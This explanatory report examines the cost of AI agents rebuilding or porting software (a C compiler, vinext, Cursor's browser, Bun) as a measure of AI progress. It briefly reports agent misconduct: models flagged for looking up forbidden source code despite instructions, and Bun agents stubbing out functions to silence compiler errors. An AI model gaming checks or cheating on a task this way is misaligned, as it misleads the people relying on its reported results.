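# The Cost of Rebuilding Existing Software as a Measure of AI Progress

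## What does it mean to measure AI by the cost of rebuilding software?

Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, rebuilt the bioinformatics toolkit gotree without seeing the original code. The job took 14 hours and cost $251. Both numbers come from *MirrorCode*, a test in which AI models have to rebuild 25 existing programs. The research group Epoch AI developed the test with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

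The proposal is to use such numbers to measure AI progress. A measurer picks an existing program and has successive generations of models rebuild it under the same conditions, recording the dollars and hours each time. If the cost of rebuilding gotree dropped to $25 with the same set-up, the same work would have become ten times cheaper. People who don't know how to interpret a three-point gain on a benchmark can understand that change.

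Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, has already used a fixed piece of software in roughly this way. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he asked successive Claude 4 models to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can execute. They had to write it from scratch, and it had to be good enough to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the kernel. These results show when models became able to do the job rather than how its cost fell. They also show a limit of the measure. A program has no rebuilding cost until some model can finish the job, so every cost series starts at the first success.

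### Agents, scaffolds, tokens and list prices

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a command but cannot run it. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools, runs its commands, feeds back the results and calls the model again. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 200 rebuilding tasks, defines an agent as a language model together with a scaffold.

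The terms "scaffold" and "harness" are used inconsistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but acknowledges that many engineers use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. More importantly, it points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together.

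The scaffold's contribution varies a great deal. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the ProgramBench tasks in two scaffolds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model's programs passed 34.87% of the tests on average. In the team's own scaffold, which splits the work into separate sessions for analysis, writing and review, they passed 55.71%. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same switch added only 1.29 percentage points, so nobody can correct for a change of scaffold with a standard factor.

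Part of the gain also came from doing more work. With a further-trained version of the Qwen model, after one round of writing the new scaffold did about as well as Claude Code (43.49% against 42.84%), and it reached 56.25% only after five rounds. The extra rounds use more tokens, which increases the user's cost.

A token is the unit of text that models process and providers charge for. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English. Providers set different prices for input (what the model reads), output (what it writes) and cached input (text it has read before, which the provider can reuse at a discount). Many models also produce reasoning tokens before they answer. These don't appear in the answer, but OpenAI bills them as output.

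The list price is the provider's public price per token, regardless of what a given user paid. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's most capable public model for technical work at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The cache price makes up a large part of an agent's bill because a model has no memory of its own, so the scaffold has to send it the record of the work so far at every step. If an agent rereads 100,000 cached tokens and writes 1,000 new ones in one step, the rereading costs two cents and the writing costs four. Without the cache, the rereading would cost 80 cents.

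Outsiders can check list prices, but what people actually pay may be quite different. The engineer who moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to another programming language put the token bill at about $165,000. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, remarked that people there do not have to pay for their tokens. A lower list price also does not guarantee a lower bill. OpenAI warns that models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and write different amounts to reach the same result. That is a good reason to track the price of a finished job instead of the price of a token.

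### How an agent works through a large job

Models write large programs in many steps. In a MirrorCode task, the agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. It writes some code, runs it, and calls a tool that checks the code against example tests. Then it reads the failures, changes the code and tries again, often for hours. When the record of the session grows longer than the model can take in, the scaffold compresses it. The agent can then lose requirements it discovered early on, so the ProgramGym scaffold has the agent write its findings to files that later sessions read.

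Carlini's compiler project used the same cycle with sixteen agents working in parallel on a shared body of code. The scaffold was a short script that started a new Claude session whenever the last one ended. Each agent had instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and choose what to do next. An agent claimed a piece of work by putting a small text file in a common folder. If two agents went for the same piece, the version-control software forced one to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file.

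This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among the agents. It stopped working on the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous test. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini worked around this by using GCC, a long-established compiler. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. A failure then pointed to the files compiled with the new compiler, and each agent could work on a different bug.

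The agents wrote the compiler, but their progress depended on skilled work by Carlini, who put most of his effort into tests and feedback of this kind. An agent with poor tests will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, until Carlini set up stricter automatic checks.

### The parts of a measurement

The cost of rebuilding software means little without a description of the job. That description starts with the target program, which is the existing software that the AI has to rebuild. ProgramBench's targets range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. Programs also change from month to month, so anyone measuring the cost has to name a version and keep to it.

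What the agent receives matters just as much. ProgramBench agents get the documentation and an executable, which is the finished program in a form they can run but not read, and never see any of the tests. MirrorCode agents also get example tests. Carlini's agents had compiler test suites and GCC to compare against. None of these agents had internet access, because an agent that can download the original source code has a different and cheaper job. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench and told them that cheating was forbidden, but a panel of AI judges still flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks. Nearly all the flagged runs involved looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain.

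The cost also depends on the acceptance test, the check that decides whether the rebuild counts as finished. Epoch AI requires the new program to print exactly what the original prints on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent, because an agent with access to all of them could pass by storing a table of answers. The gotree rebuild, which cost $251, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so the copy is near-perfect, but the task does not strictly count as solved. Passing the last few tests can be expensive, so two costs are comparable only if the rebuilds are equally successful. Even a perfect score would show only that the two programs give the same output on the inputs tested, not on every possible input.

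The number of agents affects how long a job takes far more directly than how much it costs. If sixteen agents could divide a job perfectly, they would finish it in a sixteenth of the time for about the same number of tokens. Only some jobs can be divided, as the kernel episode showed. Wall-clock time, the time from start to finish, therefore depends on how the measurer organised the work as well as on how good the model is. Anyone who reports it should also give the number of agents.

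Human help is the easiest cost to leave out. MirrorCode involves none during a run, and Carlini counted the cost of the tokens but not the labour of building the tests. Token costs alone can be misleading, because they could fall while people spend more hours planning, steering and checking, or stay the same when a new model needs far less supervision than the one before it.

### Reimplementations and ports

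"Rebuilding" a program can mean reimplementing it or porting it. A reimplementation, such as Gotree, is new code that reproduces a program's behaviour, written without the program's source code as input. A port is a translation of the program's source code into another programming language.

The Bun project was a port from Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents, about 64 at the peak, then translated 1,448 files one by one, while other agents compared the results with the originals. Sumner wanted the new code to look like a mechanical translation so that people who knew the old code could find their way around it. Bun's existing tests, which did not depend on either language, served as the acceptance test. Sumner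 monitored the work for most of its 11 days.

An agent porting a program can see from the source code what the program does and how it is divided into parts. In a reimplementation, as Epoch AI points out, the agent can't translate the program piece by piece and has to devise a structure for the whole. The two tasks also lead to different mistakes. Most of the known bugs introduced by the Bun port came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently, and an agent that never saw the old code would rarely make that mistake.

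The costs of reimplementing and porting a program therefore cannot be converted into each other and need separate series. If a measurer reimplemented a program this year and ported it next year, and the cost fell by half, the drop might come from a better model or only from giving the agent the source code. The two costs probably also grow with different things. An agent porting a program has to read all of it, including code that no test touches, while an agent reimplementing it has to reproduce only the behaviour that it can discover and that the tests check.

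### Why known software attracts measurers

When an agent rebuilds an existing program, what the software should do is already settled. Software projects usually start with someone's vague idea of what they want, and much of the work is finding out what that is. Epoch AI says the original program, its documentation and the test examples together form "a precise specification". To find out how the new version should handle an odd command, for example, the agent can run that command in the original.

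A computer can also grade rebuilt software by checking whether it prints the right output in thousands of cases. This requires no human judge, whereas experts may disagree about whether a research report is thorough. Automatic grading makes it practical to repeat the measurement with every new model, which is necessary to track the cost over time.

Because people once did this work, the AI's cost can also be compared with a human one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest MirrorCode programs would take an engineer without AI weeks to months to rebuild. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year for the port. Both figures are informed guesses, not measured times. The time it took to write the original program is no substitute for timing a rebuild, because its developers were working out what to build as they went.

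There are two obvious reasons to doubt this approach. The source code of these programs is mostly public, so a model may have been trained on it and be reproducing memorized code. Copying an existing program is also different from inventing a new one.

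## What did it cost to rebuild a compiler, a web framework and a browser?

In January and February 2026, three companies published accounts of large programs that AI agents had written for them. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a C compiler. Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers websites, spent about $1,100 on a replacement for the web framework Next.js. Cursor, which makes a code editor built around AI, produced a web browser but did not publish its cost. These figures reflect early-2026 prices, and newer models have since replaced the ones the companies used.

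Some of the three targets were more clearly defined than others. Cloudflare set out to copy the interface of one specific program. Carlini's compiler had to be compatible with GCC and compile existing C programs, but it didn't have to copy GCC. Cursor's agents had the public standards that all browsers follow, but no particular browser to match. A vaguer target makes it harder to tell when the job is finished, and therefore what it cost.

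### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini wanted an optimising compiler that could build the Linux kernel and produce code for several kinds of processor. He made a few design decisions, such as how the compiler should represent a program internally, and left the rest to Claude Opus 4.6. The agents wrote the compiler in Rust and could use only its standard library.

The agents began with compiler test suites. Once the compiler passed 99% of those tests, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. The kernel was the hardest test. GCC compiled most of its files, so the agents could work on separate bugs, and when a build failed, Carlini's script could hand some of the suspect files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked separately, and finding those pairs took more debugging.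 The method depends on having a working compiler to compare against, so building a new kind of program, with no existing version to check it against, would probably cost more.

Carlini did not steer the agents while they worked, but his test setup affected the cost. Claude can't keep track of time and would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he added a fast mode that runs a random 1% or 10% of them, with a different sample for each agent. He also gave some agents ongoing tasks, with one merging duplicate code and another working on the documentation.

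Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of about $10 a session. That figure covers only Opus 4.6, although Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a post in a discussion group for compiler writers, suggests that his instructions drew on what he had learned from those attempts. If so, the compiler's full cost includes some of the money spent on them.

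The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust. Carlini reports that it builds a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom.

The project still relied on GCC for part of the work. A PC with an x86 processor starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs at that stage. The new compiler's output for this code was more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC to compile it instead. The agents had also started on an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and combine it into an executable. Both were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. He tried hard to fix the remaining faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already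 worked. The $20,000 compiler was therefore near the limit of what Opus 4.6 could write, and spending more on the same model would probably not have finished the job.

Anthropic released the code, so outsiders could check it. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes an independent tester's attempt to build Linux 6.9 for x86 with Claude's C Compiler (CCC). The compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported around 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The tester attributes this to faulty tables in the compiler's output. Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain why his own build worked.

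The same tester compiled SQLite with the new compiler and ran 42 database operations on it. The results were correct, but the run took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds it took when GCC had compiled SQLite without optimisation. That ratio is misleading because one operation took 7,432 of the roughly 7,560 seconds. The other 41 took about two minutes in total, some 12 times as long as with GCC. Something must have gone wrong in the slow operation beyond the cause the tester gives, which is that each step runs several times slower and is repeated a billion times. That alone would make the whole operation only several times slower, however often the step repeats.

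Other measurements are less extreme. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is an April Fools' satire with real benchmarks. Across eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set for measuring processor speed, switching from GCC to the new compiler cut performance by more than 70% on average. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested a single program. Built with the new compiler, it ran 2.76 times slower than with GCC's optimisation on and 12% faster than with it off. Carlini's statement that the compiler's code is less efficient than GCC's unoptimised code is therefore a fair generalisation with at least one exception. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) found a cause of the slowness in the machine instructions, which repeatedly move values out to memory and load them back. A good compiler would keep those values in the processor's own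 fast storage.

Some faults do not show up in speed tests. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a veteran compiler writer, found that the compiler handles rare features of C but accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole data record. Its code for one common optimisation appears to have no effect. The blog attributes the missing checks to the model having learned from source code that already compiles. The tests probably contributed too, since an agent that has to make valid programs work gets little reward for rejecting invalid ones. A free test collection covers the 80 clauses of the C standard that define such invalid programs. If Carlini had included it in the acceptance test, the same compiler would have looked less complete, and a better one would have cost more.

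Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, the framework behind many modern compilers, and the C compiler Clang, reached a similar view in *The Claude C Compiler* after reading the code. He found that the first major change to the code already laid out the basic architecture, and he compares the compiler to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He considers it real progress because the model kept a large system coherent. But he thought several design choices were aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do badly on code unlike its tests. He also saw nothing new in the compiler and believes the model had learned from the code of LLVM and GCC.

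Users ran into that weakness within hours of the release. Although the compiler had passed 99% of a demanding test suite, it failed on the example in its own instructions, a program that prints a greeting, on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. It was looking in the wrong places for two standard files.

An engineer who posts on the discussion site Hacker News as ndesaulniers had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to build the Linux kernel. He was impressed by the achievement, but described a kernel that boots as one milestone, with correct and then fast code still to come. Carlini's agents reached that first milestone, and the cost of reaching the others is unknown.

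### Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js

Next.js is the most popular framework for building websites with React, a library for making web pages interactive. Vercel, the company that maintains Next.js, sells hosting for sites built with it. Gergely explains in *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* that Next.js packages a finished site in an undocumented format that suits Vercel's servers, which makes the site difficult for rival companies to host. Cloudflare, one of those rivals, built a replacement called vinext. It offers developers the same interface as Next.js but packages the site with Vite, a build tool that most of the web outside Next.js already uses.

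In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes the work, which he directed. He lists what made the job suitable for AI, and much of it was existing human work. Next.js has thorough documentation, and the model had learned its interface well in training. The public Next.js code includes thousands of tests, some of which Faulkner's team adapted. Vite already handled the difficult task of bundling a site's code, and a Vite add-on supplied another difficult piece that he says would otherwise have been "a dealbreaker".

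The model also sometimes read the Next.js source code to work out a bug. This makes vinext something between a reimplementation and a port, since the agents had the original source but did not translate it file by file.

The acceptance test consisted of more than 1,700 small tests and 380 that exercise whole pages in a browser. Faulkner, an engineering manager, first spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude (Opus 4.5, according to Gergely). He then gave the AI one task after another. Code that passed the tests was merged. When code failed, the AI got the error messages and tried again. Other agents reviewed the changes and addressed the review comments.

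The loop ran mostly by itself, but Faulkner regularly had to correct it. The AI sometimes confidently wrote plausible code that did not match what Next.js does. Faulkner decided on the architecture and priorities, and he noticed when the AI was pursuing an approach that would not work.

The project took less than a week and more than 800 sessions, which cost about $1.40 each on average. By the evening of the first day, 13 February, vinext could produce basic pages. By the third day it was deploying working sites to Cloudflare's network. The rest of the week was spent handling unusual cases, adding tests and covering more of the interface. The $1,100 does not include Faulkner's own time, which probably cost Cloudflare more than the tokens did.

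At release, vinext covered 94% of the features a developer can call on in Next.js 16, but this does not mean that 94% of the work was done. Gergely assumes that the missing 6% contains complicated edge cases, which tend to be expensive. One missing feature that many Next.js sites rely on was preparing pages in advance, when a developer builds the site.

On a test site with 33 routes, vinext finished its build in 1.67 seconds, compared with 7.38 for Next.js, and sent 57% less code to the visitor's browser. With an older version of Vite, vinext's build took 4.64 seconds, so much of the speed came from an improvement by Vite's developers rather than from the AI's work.

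Faulkner announced that customers were already running vinext "in production". Gergely points out that this meant a beta version of one government website, which the announcement mentioned only much further down. In the same announcement, however, Faulkner called vinext experimental and warned that nobody had yet tried it with heavy traffic.

Other developers argued about how much credit the AI deserved. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* quotes one who thought Cloudflare could not have managed without Next.js's own tests, and Faulkner says much the same. Faulkner also said that about 95% of vinext is "pure Vite", meaning that this share of the new code would work on any company's servers, not only Cloudflare's. Another developer misread the remark and concluded that the real achievement was Vite, which people had built. Vinext does depend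 on Vite, but nobody has measured how much that saved.

The most serious problems concerned security. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced that his company had confirmed seven vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare and had an incentive to publicise the flaws, but that doesn't make them less dangerous. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, a security firm's own examination of the code, Pedhapati and Jaiswal note that most of vinext's tests checked whether features worked. Such tests can confirm that a page appears for an ordinary visitor, but they don't check what happens when someone sends a request designed to get at another user's data.

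Cloudflare has kept working on vinext. When researchers disclosed new flaws in React and Next.js in May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) stated that the latest release of vinext had none of them. The notice does not cover the seven flaws that Vercel had found in vinext. The work of finding and repairing security holes came after the week that Faulkner priced, and people using vinext for a real site need that work as much as the features.

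### Cursor's web browser

Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge of Cursor's browser project, instead wanted to find out how to organise very large numbers of agents, and used the browser as a difficult task for them. He reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

The agents had copies of the official standards for web pages and for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, adds that the agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model that can interpret pictures. Unlike Carlini's agents, they could also add outside libraries, and Lin had not told them which parts they had to write themselves.

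There was no fixed test for when the browser was finished. Lin had earlier required the code to compile at every step, but one small error could then halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. He dropped the requirement and accepted a low, steady rate of errors in exchange for speed.

Lin had first tried an arrangement much like Carlini's, in which equal agents claimed tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents worked no faster than two or three would have, because most of them were waiting for access to the file. In the final version, planning agents divided up the work and other agents carried it out. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were working at the same time at the peak.

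People could stop the agents during a run but not redirect them. The human work took place between runs, when Lin changed the instructions in response to what had gone wrong, as he recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Vague wording had led agents to implement obscure features, and the first simple browser had a structure that could not grow into a full one. The successful week came after much trial and error, and Lin does not report what that cost either.

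Lin gives the amount of computing only as "trillions of tokens". At 20 cents per million tokens, the rate that Anthropic now charges for cached text on Claude Fable 5.2, a single trillion would cost $200,000. Cursor's real cost could be well above or below that, since new text costs far more than cached text and an AI company may not pay list prices. A screenshot in Willison's interview gives more precise figures for one group of agents working on page styling in a later run. After about 46 hours, the group had processed 12.9 billion tokens in one direction, apparently input, and 514 million in the other. That is more than six times as many tokens as Carlini's whole project used.

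In the demonstration for Willison, Cursor's browser was usable but a little slow at displaying pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still writing the JavaScript code. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), a Cursor engineer said he would not delete Chrome for the new browser.

That demonstration came after a week of criticism. Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code would not compile, and that a search back through the last 100 changes had found no version that compiled cleanly. Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the system sometimes leaves the code in an incomplete state, and posted a newer version that fixed the problem. Both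 accounts fit with Lin's decision to tolerate errors. They also mean that the widely reported "week" ended with a program that other people could not run.

The second dispute was over the words "from scratch". Cursor's chief executive had said that the browser's rendering engine was written from scratch, with its own JavaScript engine. A commenter, nindalf, found components from Servo, an existing browser engine, and a library for running JavaScript among the browser's outside libraries. He concluded that the browser was mostly Servo "with extra steps".

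That went too far, since another participant in the discussion checked the code and found that it used the Servo components only for limited jobs, such as splitting a page's text into its basic elements. An outside library also handled two common methods of arranging items on a page. Lin conceded that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves, but listed many others that they were developing, including most of the page layout and the JavaScript engine. He told Willison that an agent had added the JavaScript library as a stopgap instead of waiting for the agents building the real one. A later run had explicit rules about which libraries were off limits. Overall, the browser had a large amount of new code and some important borrowed parts, which is less than the chief executive claimed.

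The size of the code also drew criticism. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, called the browser "incredibly bloated" in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He pointed out that Servo and Ladybird, another independent browser, do much more with about a million lines each.

The critic who could not compile Cursor's browser then built his own by directing a single agent for three days. The agent wrote 20,000 lines of Rust that used no outside Rust libraries but relied on the operating system to draw text and images. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) describes opening his blog in the browser and finding everything in the right place except for one missing picture. Willison had previously thought that such a job would need elaborate teams of agents and millions of lines of code.

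Cursor's browser aimed to do far more than the other one. Still, at showing a simple page, one agent guided by a skilled person came surprisingly close to what thousands of agents had produced. Much of Cursor's spending evidently went on testing a way of organising agents, so its token count is a poor estimate of the minimum needed to build a browser.

### Why cost per line does not make the cases comparable

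The table sets the four projects side by side. The costs are for tokens only.

| | C compiler | vinext | Cursor's browser | One-agent browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token cost | Just under $20,000 | About $1,100 | Not published | Not published |
| Wall-clock time | Two weeks | Under a week | About a week | Three days |
| Scale of the work | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions | Over 800 sessions | About 2,000 agents at peak | One agent |
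| New code | About 100,000 lines | About 67,000 lines | Over a million lines | 20,000 lines |
| Human role | Built tests, did not steer | Planned and steered throughout | Revised instructions between runs | Steered throughout |
| Existing software it relied on | GCC for comparison and one boot stage | Vite, Next.js tests | Parts of Servo, other libraries | Operating system's text and image drawing |
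| State at release | Builds Linux, slow output | 94% of interface, security flaws | Shows pages, no JavaScript | Shows simple pages |

Cost per line of code is a misleading way to compare these projects. The compiler cost about 20 cents a line and vinext about 1.6 cents, roughly a twelvefold difference, but the count for vinext leaves out Vite, the existing tool that handles much of the process of building a site. If Faulkner's agents had also needed to write a build tool, the total cost would have risen, and probably the cost per line too, because they would have lost a well-tested foundation. The projects also received different amounts of human steering. Faulkner's attention may have saved many tokens that an unsupervised agent would have wasted on dead ends, and the calculation doesn't include his time.

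It is also unclear which lines to count. Gergely counts 194,000 lines in the core of Next.js and nearly 2 million in all its public code, including tests, bundled libraries and its own build tool. For Cursor's browser, Lin reported more than a million lines and Willison about 1.6 million. R&D World quotes a colleague of Lin's who put it at 1.3 million after six days, while the chief executive announced more than 3 million. Whatever Cursor spent, its cost per line could vary by a factor of three depending on the count used.

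A more serious problem with cost per line is that more code is not a better result. If an agent writes the same function three times, the number of lines goes up and the cost per line goes down. Carlini assigned one of his agents to find and merge such duplicates. Its work raised the total cost and shortened the program, and both changes raised the cost per line.

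## What did it cost to port a large program from its source code?

Porting Bun from Zig to Rust took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list price. Sumner, who created Bun and ran the port, has published an unusually detailed account of it. He has a stake in how the port is judged, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so most people outside Anthropic could not have repeated it at the time.

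Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to write the code that releases memory when the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory. If the program releases the same memory twice, or uses it after releasing it, it may crash. Bun's developers kept having to fix such bugs. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner did not initially expect the port to work, but after a few days so many tests were passing that he decided to adopt the new code.

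### From the porting guide to a passing test suite

Sumner's porting guide matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Translating to Rust also required knowing which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, and for how long, but this information was not written down in the Zig code. Agents worked it out by tracing every data field through the program. Two other agents checked each answer, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult.

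He then tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that one agent translated the three files by following the guide, another translated them "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third turned the differences between the two versions into new rules. The trial exposed two serious faults that would otherwise have spread through the program.

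The full run went wrong within two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the code, and some of them ran commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy. The translation then went quickly. According to his log, the agents added nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first day of commits (saved changes). None of that code worked yet, and later commits rewrote part of it. The other ten days were spent mostly on making it work.

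Two "adversarial" reviewers, also Claude, checked each change. They worked in separate sessions, without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library function to close a connection, then immediately released memory that the library still needed to close it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

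The agents next had to fix compiler errors. The Zig code was a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 smaller ones so that it would compile faster. Rust does not allow circular dependencies between such units, so agents had to work out where the code that caused them belonged. Resolving these dependencies revealed about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, or wrote long comments to justify a workaround. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and a few hours later the agents had stopped using them.

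The agents then worked through Bun's test suite, which on Linux has 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million checks. In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, but two days later the number was down to 23. Windows took longest, but by 14 May the suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the suite pass.

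*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 6,755 commits, of which 88 came from Sumner's own computer. Those 88 commits understate his part because, when agents made mistakes, he usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code himself, and the resulting fixes appear in the history as theirs.

### How good the port was

The $165,000 covers only the tokens used before the merge. In *Bun 1.4* (2026), Sumner and four colleagues announced the first stable release in Rust on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. During those weeks, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed the problems found. Sumner doesn't give a price for this work. Not all 14 weeks should be counted as work on the port, because the release also contained many new features.

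By July, the team knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. One involved an assertion, a check that programmers insert to confirm that something they expect is true. In the Zig code, the assertion also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build. The agent translated it into a similar-looking Rust assertion, but Rust removes this kind from the finished builds that users receive. In those builds, the file was never added to the list, and some pages stopped refreshing properly. Developers who tested a debug build, which keeps the assertions, would not have seen the problem.

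Another fault arose because an agent had used a temporary number for the size of a table and never replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Rust's automatic release of memory helped, but so did better tools for finding leaks.

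About 4% of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust allows operations that its compiler can't check. Most of these blocks are a single line, often a call to a library written in C or C++. The share should fall as the team tidies the code, but it won't reach zero while Bun depends on those libraries.

People outside the Bun team have since used the port. Claude Code has run on it since June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. The Zig version had leaked memory and lost connections for Prisma, a database and hosting company. When Prisma tested the Rust version for these problems, neither recurred, and it launched a hosting service on that version.

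### Did the tests justify trusting the code?

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, questions whether Sumner could trust the tests to catch the errors in a million lines of code that no person had fully reviewed. The same tests had failed to catch the memory bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, and much of the piece is about Sumner's conduct as a manager, but the argument about the tests is a serious one.

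This time the tests only had to detect places where the new version of Bun behaved differently from the old one, not find the old version's bugs. They missed at least 19 such differences. Kelley is right that passing the test suite did not prove the two versions equivalent, but he goes too far in calling the code "unreviewed". AI reviewers checked every change, and Sumner himself compared much of the code with the original.

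*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends Sumner by pointing to his procedure, including the guide, the trial and the reviews. This answers the charge of carelessness well, but it doesn't show that the tests covered enough. Sumner's own account, published the day before Kelley's post, gives more relevant evidence. After the merge, his team began fuzzing every parser in Bun, feeding each one huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. By July, some 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing can find faults that no fixed test looks for, although it's best at finding crashes and can miss wrong answers.

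The two men also disagree about whether Bun's developers used fuzzing. Sumner writes that his team fuzzed parts of the Zig version around the clock, while Kelley recalls the developers telling him that they did no fuzzing. They may be describing different periods.

Kelley's objection to crediting Rust with Bun's smaller size is stronger. On Windows, the program shrank from 94 to 76 megabytes, but by Sumner's own figures, the port saved only 3.8 of those 18 megabytes and other improvements saved the rest.

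A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread about Kelley's post on a Zig forum, disputes the price and argues that a traditional rewrite would have produced code in the normal Rust style, whereas Bun's team still has to pay to clean up a literal translation. The criticism is fair if the $165,000 is meant to be the price of a finished rewrite. But Sumner had always planned to clean up the code later, so the figure is better read as the price of a faithful translation.

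### Ports at Ladybird and GitHub

Ladybird's developers had already ported part of their browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in February. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes directing the work with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The part he chose reads JavaScript and turns it into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine carries out. The port came to about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks. He thinks it would have taken him several months by hand. He doesn't report a token cost.

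Kling required the new code to produce exactly the same bytecode as the old. The port caused no failures in 65,359 tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every piece of JavaScript on the pages he visited. This check is stricter than Bun's because it can reveal differences that no test covers. Ladybird (2026) kept the C++ version as a fallback when it made the Rust version the default.

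The Bun port produced about thirty times as much code as Kling's port, in less time. Better models probably helped, but the two men also worked differently. Kling steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, deciding what to port and what the Rust should look like. Sumner set up loops that could run overnight.

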